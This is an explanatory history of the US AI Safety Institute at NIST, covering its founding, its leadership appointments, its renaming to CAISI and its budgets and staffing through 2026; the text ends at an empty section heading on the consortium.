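# How the US Commerce Department and NIST created the AI Safety Institute and chose its leaders

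## How the institute was announced and on what authority it stood

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a federal office for testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and developing guidance on its safe use. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The executive branch had founded the institute without Congress, which let it move within days but also left the next administration free to change the institute.

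### Why a measurement agency

Commerce is the cabinet department for business and trade, and Gina Raimondo headed it under President Joe Biden. NIST is its agency for measurement science and technical standards, the agreed methods that laboratories and companies use for testing. Companies follow NIST's AI guidance voluntarily, and NIST does not regulate them.

The agency had already released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, which NIST (2023) described as a voluntary resource for organisations that want to manage the risks of their AI systems. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) explained the choice of NIST by citing its "long history of producing scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks". In their statements, neither she nor NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, mentioned any other agency that might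 have housed the institute.

The argument is persuasive because a government that wants to judge whether a model is dangerous first needs a test that others will accept. But an office inside NIST cannot require a company to hand over a model, so the institute would depend on developers agreeing to cooperate.

### What Biden's order asked for

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to the agencies of the executive branch. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and covers immigration, civil rights and privacy as well as safety. It assigned much of the technical work to the Secretary of Commerce, usually "acting through" the director of NIST.

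| Section | Task for Commerce or NIST | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i) | Guidelines for safe AI, including a generative-AI companion to the Risk Management Framework, and work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities | 270 days |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm), and testing environments | 270 days |
| 4.2(a) | Compulsory reports from developers of the most powerful models | 90 days |
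| 4.4(b)(ii) | Work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids | 180 days |
| 4.5(a) | A report on authenticating, labelling and detecting AI-generated content | 240 days |
| 9(b) | Guidelines on differential privacy, a way to share facts about a group while limiting what leaks about individuals | 365 days |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Tools to help federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI | 90 days after guidance from the White House budget office |
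| 11(b) | A plan for international work on AI standards | 270 days |

The 270-day tasks fell due on 26 July 2024. Section 4.1 comes closest to describing the institute's work. In section 4.2, by contrast, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could, for example, help a non-expert build a biological weapon. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

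Those reports had to include the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, so this voluntary guidance would have shaped compulsory reports. But the Secretary held the power to demand the reports, and Commerce did not list that power among the institute's functions.

### Two speeches on one day

The administration announced the institute on Wednesday 1 November, two days after the signing. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in a speech at the US Embassy in London as one of several White House measures, according to Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023). Raimondo also announced it at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit. Sandle and Holton, reporting for Reuters, attributed the announcement to Raimondo alone.

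Other accounts conflated the two speeches. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* placed Harris's announcement in a speech at Bletchley Park, an easy mistake because she also attended the summit. NIST's own release of 2 November placed the announcement at the summit and named only Raimondo, while remarks that NIST (2023) published from a workshop on 17 November credited both women. The joint credit is the accurate one because they gave separate speeches about the same decision.

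The White House and Raimondo described the institute somewhat differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), which set out Harris's announcements, included technical guidance for regulators considering rules or enforcement on watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. Raimondo spoke mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the danger that people would misuse them or that the models would not behave as intended. She added a consortium of outside organisations and a promise of a formal partnership with the new UK institute.

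Commerce's own release that day, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), is closer to Raimondo's speech. It gave the institute the lead in federal work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would also help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments where researchers could study emerging risks and address known ones.

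Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported that these tasks came from Biden's order. That is true of the standards, the content work and the testing environments, but less so of the evaluation of models. Biden had told NIST to write guidance and benchmarks for evaluations and to help developers red-team their own systems, but not to test companies' models itself. The administration thus added the institute's distinctive function two days after the order, which had not required it.

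### An institute that no law created

The order also did not name an AI safety institute, though Biden used it to set up other bodies. He established a White House AI Council in section 12, and in other sections he told the Department of Homeland Security to form an AI Safety and Security Board and the health department to form an AI task force. He gave Commerce and NIST tasks and left them to decide how to organise the work.

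Neither the Commerce release nor the White House fact sheet cites a statute as the institute's legal basis. Commerce headed its release "At the Direction of President Biden", and NIST called the institute and its consortium part of the agency's response to the executive order. Raimondo and Locascio probably used the powers NIST already had, grouped the new work under a new name, and relied on the President's instruction to give it priority. The order provided no money. Under section 13, agencies had to carry it out within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress grants for a fiscal year.

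This route was fast. NIST invited organisations to join the consortium on 2 November and held its first workshop on 17 November, less than three weeks after Biden signed the order. The institute's leaders were named in February 2024. A founding statute would have needed votes in both chambers of Congress, which can take a long time, as the attempts to pass one show.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a Senate bill on 18 April 2024. It would have authorised the institute by name and created testing facilities with the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Cantwell reported a rewritten version from committee on 18 December 2024, and it was placed on the Senate's calendar, according to the timeline in The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial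 Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The Senate never voted on it.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill on 9 September 2024. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9497* (2024) would have amended the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to establish an AI centre, which suggests that the act did not already provide for one. The House Science Committee passed the bill two days later, and the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the centre would examine, among the bill's supporters. The sponsors had already dropped "safety" from the centre's name, which AGORA's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Both bills lapsed when that Congress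 ended in January 2025.

A statute would have given the institute more protection from a new administration. A new president can revoke an order, and a new secretary can rename an office or rewrite its mission, but only Congress can repeal an act of Congress. A statute would not have guaranteed a budget, since Congress votes money separately. Congress can also fund an office without authorising it in a law of its own, as it did when it appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026.

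That was still the case in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a new Obernolte bill that would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Senators had their own bill, which Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises as creating a NIST centre with mostly voluntary standards and testing.

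### The British partnership and the strategic vision

Raimondo kept her Bletchley promise within five months. On 1 April 2024, she and Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what governments intend to do together and is usually not binding. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it "the culmination of that commitment".

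In a statement to members of parliament on 16 April, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan listed the planned activities. The two institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. The joint test was the only commitment with a number that an outsider could check. Contracts could restrict sharing because a developer that gives one institute early access to a model can forbid it to pass on what it learns.

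Raimondo released the institute's fullest statement of purpose, a strategic vision, in May 2024 as a second international summit opened in Seoul. It rested on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the obstacles as a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI, underdeveloped testing and validation methods, and limited national and international coordination.

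Three goals followed from these: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices, and to support the institutions and communities that work on it. The institute planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluation and reducing risks, and conduct and coordinate research. The emphasis had moved towards measurement since Harris's list of the previous November. Commerce's summary of the vision does not mention guidance for regulators, algorithmic discrimination or watermarking.

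The vision also included a plan to expand the British arrangement into a network. Raimondo wanted to link the institute with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office, and to bring them together near San Francisco later that year. The institute had recently established a presence in the area to help with recruiting.

### Revocation and the change to CAISI

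President Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required Trump's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

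The revocation removed the presidential tasks that had justified the institute but did not close it, since the order had not created it. The institute kept its name for more than four months. Its future now depended on the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, because it was part of his department.

Lutnick announced his choice in June 2025. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides by NIST's acting director, described a plan "to reform" the institute into CAISI under the direction of President Trump. As when the institute was created in 2023, the president gave a direction and the commerce secretary made an announcement, without a vote in Congress.

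The mission moved towards industry and security. CAISI was to be the US government's main contact for companies that wanted to test commercial AI systems or do joint research on them. According to SSTI, an organisation that works on technology-based economic development, the Commerce announcement also said CAISI would develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. Algorithmic discrimination and the authentication of AI-generated content, both prominent in November 2023, were not among the announced duties.

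Even so, the office stayed inside NIST, kept evaluating models, and still relied on companies' consent. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had supported the 2024 House bill, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was right about model testing, which Raimondo had treated as the core mission, but much less of Harris's fuller list survived.

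The centre was renamed a second time between late June and early November 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the centre's 2025 description almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". By then the centre's influence was in doubt. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judged that the administration had "sidelined" the centre, which had only a peripheral role that year in the decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that no statute barred.

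## How the leaders were chosen and what each was to do

Raimondo appointed the institute's leaders in two rounds. On 7 February 2024, three months after the announcement at Bletchley Park, she named a director and a chief technology officer. On 16 April she added five more officials. Four of the seven came from the executive branch. No law had created the institute's posts, so none needed a Senate vote. Commerce described no search, shortlist or competition for either round. The best guide to Raimondo's reasons is the list of duties and careers that the department published.

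### The director and the chief technology officer

Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House, where she was a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council, the staff that coordinates economic policy. She worked there on financial regulation and technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she would manage the institute and coordinate its work with other AI projects in the department, NIST and across the government.

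Kelly had trained as a lawyer, and her main qualification was her work on Executive Order 14110. She had led efforts on its domestic parts, including competition, privacy and support for workers and consumers, and had helped lead talks with allies on AI governance. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called her "a driving force" behind the order. She knew what the White House wanted from the institute and said the order's tasks would come first. This also tied the institute closely to one president's programme, although Kelly hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

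Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, brought scientific experience and a link to NIST, where she was a senior research scientist and had led the development of the AI Risk Management Framework. Most recently she had been associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. At the institute, she was to lead key technical programmes and shape research, guidance and evaluations of AI models, including large language models. Commerce listed no work at a frontier AI company for either woman, and in April Raimondo appointed someone with that experience.

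### Five more posts

The April appointments gave the institute separate leads for testing, strategy, operations and outside relations.

| Official | Post | Main duties | Background at appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Leadership, oversight and coordination across government | White House National Economic Council |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Technical programmes | NIST |
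| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Tests of frontier models | Founder of a non-profit research organisation |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Strategy and its presentation to outsiders | University of Southern California |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Staff, decisions and operations | Economic Development Administration, part of Commerce |
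| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Relations with civil society | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Work with foreign institutes and standards bodies | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |

Christiano was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, concentrating on capabilities that could threaten national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He would also contribute guidance on running such tests and on reducing risks. At OpenAI he had led the language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on keeping AI systems in line with human interests.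 He also launched a project, now part of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), to test frontier models independently of their developers.

Christiano's and Tabassi's duties both included evaluating advanced models, and Commerce did not explain how the two would divide that work. Christiano seems to have ended up with most of it. In a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) said Christiano's area included the tests and the detailed agreements that gave the institute access to companies' models. Reich also called him the chief technology officer, which had been Tabassi's title. Christiano may have taken over the title by then, or Reich may have misremembered it.

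Russell was to shape the institute's strategy, help carry it out and explain it to the public. He held a doctorate in social anthropology and directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Earlier he had spent more than a decade as a programme manager at two government agencies that fund ambitious research, one for the military and one for the intelligence services. He had also helped set up a similar agency for health. The strategic vision that Raimondo released in May 2024 fell within his duties, but he may not have written it.

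Reich and Latonero dealt with people outside the US government. Reich, a political philosopher, was to bring in the views of civil society organisations. Stanford lent him to the institute and kept paying his salary under a law that lets outside institutions pay people who become full-time federal employees.

Latonero would work with other countries toward common approaches to guidance, testing and standards. He had been deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office at the White House, where he helped lead international AI policy, including work on the executive order. Before that, he worked at NIST on the Risk Management Framework. Of the April group, only he and Campbell moved directly from other federal jobs, although Russell knew the government well.

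The division of work was looser in practice than on paper. Reich recalled helping to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, which was in Latonero's field. He also wanted to use the institute as "a kind of bully pulpit" to press AI researchers to develop professional norms as strong as those in medicine and law. Commerce had not listed that among his duties. Reich thought he was about the fifth person the institute hired, so in April 2024 the seven leaders had few staff to direct.

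### Campbell's role

Campbell was to coordinate the institute's staff and decision-making and to design, carry out and oversee its operations, combining the work of a chief of staff and a chief operating officer. She had been deputy chief operating officer of the Economic Development Administration, a Commerce agency that supports regional economies, where she managed internal operations for 300 staff at headquarters and six regional offices. She also ran major projects there, including the agency's COVID response and its programmes under the American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law, and the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductors and research. Earlier, she had been associate general counsel and acting general counsel at the Inter-American Foundation, a federal development agency. Unlike Campbell, the institute's testing lead came from outside government.

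An "acting" official does a job temporarily, without a permanent appointment. In its report on the April appointments, Axios called Campbell "chief of staff and acting chief operating officer", which suggests that Campbell held only the operating post temporarily. Commerce did not say why that appointment was temporary or whether it was looking for someone else.

NIST created her staff page, *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024), on 22 March 2024, more than three weeks before Raimondo's announcement, so the department had probably chosen her by then. Later records of her work are sparse. NIST last updated the page on 27 June 2025, but this is poor evidence that she held the post that summer. The page still used the institute's old name, weeks after Lutnick had announced the change to CAISI, and still described her duties in the future tense.

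In slides for a March 2026 meeting, NIST (2026) introduced Andrew Kane as chief of staff and mentioned no chief operating officer. Neither the slides nor Campbell's staff page records when she left, where she went or what she decided while she was there.

### The dispute over Christiano

Objections to Christiano began before Raimondo announced his appointment. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, one of whom alleged that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. Raimondo had reportedly chosen him directly, although VentureBeat described the post as non-political.

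The staff were concerned about Christiano's association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity deserves priority. They feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Critics of effective altruism argue that its focus on human extinction draws effort away from present problems such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Members of the House Science Committee had already put pressure on NIST over the institute by complaining about a possible research grant to RAND, a think tank also linked to the movement.

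Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, defended the choice of Christiano. He told VentureBeat that Biden's order gave NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also wrote on X that the order's tight deadlines required the fast hiring. Christiano's career supports the claim that he was qualified to design tests of AI models. However, Commerce listed no training in biology, chemistry or nuclear science for him, so the institute would still need specialists in those fields.

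Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. He said that NIST had always done methodical, well-grounded measurement, and that evaluating hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was "uncharted territory". He thought Commerce's leaders had to make sure appointments fit NIST's mission and methods. He hoped that if the agency's "superstar scientists" quit, Raimondo would weigh the loss and think again.

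His point about method was more serious than the complaint about Christiano's associations. Any head of testing would have had to show that an experiment on a model could reveal a danger that had not yet occurred. A person's ties to a movement are weak evidence of whether such a test is sound, and other scientists can judge the test if the institute publishes its methods.

The evidence for an internal revolt is weak. VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to leave, and it published before Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano had replied to its questions. Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment the following month. Commerce gave the news first to Axios, which printed praise for Christiano from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar said the hire showed that Commerce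 was dealing with AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". The article did not include individual endorsements of the other four appointees, so the department may have expected questions about Christiano in particular.

Some coverage focused on his views. SiliconANGLE (2024) opened with his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. But neither Axios nor FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* mentioned a resignation at NIST. VentureBeat had reported only threats to resign, and none of these outlets identified anyone who followed through, though a scientist could have left quietly or later.

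### When the seven left

Reich has the earliest known departure date of the seven. His last day was 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. He said in his March talk that he had seriously considered staying, but he was spending his sabbatical on the job and wanted time for other projects before returning to full duty at Stanford that September. The institute's uncertain future also influenced his decision.

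Kelly left in February 2025, after about a year as director. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's mission remained crucial, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. The article also noted that under her the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, said she "built a startup that got things done within the bureaucracy", according to the news report *US AI Safety Institute director leaves* (2025).

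The other departures are harder to date. Reich said in March 2025 that a few more people had left by choice, but he did not name them, and he believed that the vast majority of the staff hired under Biden were still there. He spoke of Christiano in the present tense, which is a weak sign that Christiano had stayed. He gave no leaving date or destination for Tabassi, Russell or Latonero. None of the original seven appears in NIST's March 2026 slides, but the slides name only three officials, so this is weak evidence that all seven had left.

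### The directors after Kelly

It is also unclear who ran the office right after Kelly left. Reich mentioned no successor when he described her departure. A year later, NIST introduced CAISI through Kane, its chief of staff, and named no director.

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then dropped him. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, but the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described a director hired and then fired within days, without naming him. Commerce told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell noted that Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was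 then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but did not report that as the reason.

The department chose Chris Fall instead, and a NIST spokesperson confirmed the appointment in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later became a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Immediately before his appointment, he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

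Fall resigned in July 2026, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department had called him "the next Director", and nothing in its statement to Mitchell suggested a short term. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting director of the centre. Commerce expected to announce a permanent head within weeks.

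It had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the head of NIST was still doing both jobs. Raman's authority was uncertain by then. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. According to the same report, three of the centre's senior officials were now to move to the White House and report to the two men. In November the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026).

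## How much money and how many staff the institute had

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal 2024 and up to $10 million on CAISI in fiscal 2026. A federal technology fund awarded the institute another $10 million in July 2024. The Biden administration requested far more for 2025 but did not get it. There is much less evidence about staff, but it suggests the office was small throughout.

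### The first $10 million

The institute started without its own budget because Biden's order had provided no money. On 5 January 2024, the Republican senators Todd Young and Michael Rounds and the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to the Senate's appropriators to ask for $10 million (U.S. Senate, 2024). They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do, to help form a joint research centre for evaluation methods and safety research, and to support the consortium.

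Congress agreed in March, more than five months into the fiscal year. Chuck Schumer presented the "up to $10 million" as a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. The four senators welcomed it as "initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

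Congress did not give NIST an extra $10 million, although both statements sound as if it had. The figure came from the explanatory statement, a document that accompanies a spending law and tells agencies how to divide the money. It allowed up to $10 million "within the funds provided", so NIST had to take the money from a research budget that Congress was cutting.

In *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from NIST's budget planning office, Szakal (2024) reported that the agency's research funding had fallen from $890 million to $857 million. NIST would "reprogram" up to $10 million of the $857 million, moving the money from other research.

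Research funding fell by 3.7%. If NIST moved the full $10 million, its other research had about $847 million left, 4.9% less than the year before. NIST also planned to keep many fields at their 2023 level, including quantum science, cybersecurity and forensic science, so the savings had to come from other programmes. Szakal did not name the programmes that lost money. So NIST scientists had a financial reason to resent the institute, besides the reported objections to Christiano.

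NIST's total budget fell by 10.3%, from $1,627.3 million in 2023 to $1,460.0 million in 2024. These totals include money that only passes through NIST to projects that members of Congress earmark for outside organisations. That money fell from $394.8 million to $303.0 million, about 21% of the 2024 total. Without it, NIST's funding fell by only 6.1%, and more of that drop came from buildings than from research.

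The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from NIST's *FY 2025*, a summary of that year's budget request, and those for 2026 come from the explanatory statement that the Senate Appropriations Committee published.

| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (requested) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 | 843.9 |
| NIST buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 | 128.0 |
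| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Earmarked outside projects | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,847.1 |

### The dispute over research grants

In December 2023, before the senators wrote their letter, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to Locascio about NIST's plan to spend some of the institute's money on awards to outside researchers, including one expected to go to RAND. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition or explained how it would choose the recipients.

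The complaint about process was reasonable, whatever one thinks of RAND's links to effective altruism. The institute had at most $10 million to spend, so a single large award could have taken much of its first budget. The recipient might also have helped decide how the government tests AI models. An open competition would have answered the objection, but it would have taken time, and the institute had deadlines in July 2024.

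### The Technology Modernization Fund

The second $10 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to the federal government's own technology. A board of government IT officials oversees the fund, so the institute did not need another vote in Congress. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing and property, announced the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, along with $3.8 million for a nuclear emergency system at the Energy Department.

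The case for the award was that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system before using it. The institute would build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, issue guidance and do technical research. GSA expected a central testing service to save the government "billions of dollars" but gave no calculation.

The award could double the institute's money, to as much as $20 million. But it was a single award, and the institute may not have received it all at once because the fund pays out in increments. The award's stated purpose was also narrower than the institute's. Helping a federal agency choose a safe product overlaps with testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, but the two jobs need partly different tests and specialists.

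### The request for 2025

The Biden administration wanted a much larger programme. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* requested an extra $47.7 million for AI, on top of a base of $35.0 million. The increase would have paid for both the institute and wider NIST work, such as helping organisations use the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST did not specify how much would go to the institute.

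Locascio told the House Science Committee in May 2024, in her testimony *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, that the request included $50.0 million for the goals of the executive order and the institute. She did not explain the extra $2.3 million. It may be money that NIST already had, because she described the quantum research money as an increase over 2024 but did not describe the AI money that way. She may also have rounded up.

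The request is also the most detailed staffing plan from the institute's first year. NIST wanted to add 44 posts to the 28 on its existing AI budget line:

| Type of post | New posts requested |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 14 |
| IT specialists | 12 |
| Social scientists | 10 |
| Programme managers | 4 |
| Administrative and technical support | 4 |

NIST expected to fill the posts gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 33 full-time workers in the first year. The ten posts for social scientists suggest that it still meant to study the effects of AI on people as well as the capabilities of models. The highest salary in the plan was $163,796, far below what leading AI companies paid senior researchers.

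Pay and benefits came to $5.7 million, about 12% of the increase. NIST budgeted $14.0 million for grants and similar payments and $13.5 million for research and development contracts, so 58% of the increase would have gone to outside organisations. With this much money, it would have mattered much more how NIST chose those organisations, which the House committee had already asked about in the case of RAND.

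NIST set one measure of success for the programme, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate using new testing facilities. It promised to evaluate three in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, and expected to evaluate none without the increase. This was a modest target for $47.7 million, and it did not cover how many frontier models the institute would test or whether it would find anything dangerous in them.

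Congress did not grant the increase. It funded fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, which largely continues existing spending. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of the following year's bill, implies that NIST received about $1.46 billion in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024. The institute therefore still depended on what NIST could spare from its research account and whatever remained of the technology award.

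### Staff and the dismissals of 2025

Reich recalled that the institute had hired only about five people by April 2024. That May, Raimondo announced a presence near San Francisco, which put recruiters close to the AI companies, but the institute could not match the companies' pay. The 28 existing posts in the budget request covered NIST's AI work more widely, so they are not a headcount for the institute.

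New offices were especially exposed to the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. The administration froze civilian hiring in January 2025 and then moved to cut probationary employees, who have recently been hired or moved into a post and are easier to dismiss than established staff. Because the institute had hired nearly all its staff within about the previous year, a large share of them were probably on probation.

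In February Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees across the agency, and that the institute would be among the offices hit hardest. The best evidence of what followed at the institute comes from Reich, who said in March that he believed most of the staff hired under Biden were still there. His account does not fit a mass dismissal at the institute in February, but he had left in January, so his knowledge was probably second-hand, and there could have been dismissals after he spoke.

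The threat of job losses may still have pushed staff to leave, since specialists in testing AI models had plenty of other jobs to choose from. Kelly also left that February, and the hiring freeze made it harder to replace anyone who departed.

### Funding in 2026

Congress returned to the $10 million figure for fiscal 2026. The House passed the spending bill 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ. It took effect on 23 January 2026, as Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026) records.

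The explanatory statement from the Senate Appropriations Committee required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. It allowed "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, so NIST could give CAISI less. Later accounts have made the $10 million sound firmer than it was. U.S. House's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked in April for more money, described it as "allocated" to CAISI. The Associated Press used the same word in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

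The statement is separate from the law's main text, but Section 4 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as the formal statement that House and Senate negotiators attach to a compromise bill. The statement also added to NIST's work, which now included evaluating foreign AI models and comparing Chinese and American AI capabilities.

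NIST's overall budget rose sharply that year, to $1,847.1 million, but 36% of it went to earmarked outside projects. Funding for the agency's own research fell again, to $843.9 million, which was 1.6% less than in 2024 before adjusting for inflation. CAISI was competing for money within that smaller research budget.

Congress gave NIST's staff some protection. Federal Budget IQ reported that agencies covered by the law must tell Congress 45 days before they issue layoff notices, and that they cannot freely move money or reorganise. These rules would make it harder to repeat February 2025 quickly, but they don't help NIST keep people who want to leave.

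### The comparison with Britain

The UK institute has had far more money. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. But the $10 million is a ceiling on one part of NIST's AI spending, while the British figure is the UK institute's full budget. CAISI may also have drawn on other NIST staff and equipment.

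Even the whole $55 million that Congress reserved for AI at NIST is only about two-thirds of the British figure, and it includes research that has little to do with testing frontier models. Britain spends more by either measure, although most of the companies whose models both institutes want to test are American.

Pressure for a larger budget grew during 2026. The House members who wrote in April wanted "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work for fiscal 2027, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Obernolte bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise funding for the centre, Roll Call reported, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

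NIST does not appear to have published a current headcount for the centre. In November 2026 the Associated Press called it "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some of its work continues through companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released a 600-question chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre.

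## How the consortium and the TRAINS taskforce brought in outside expertise

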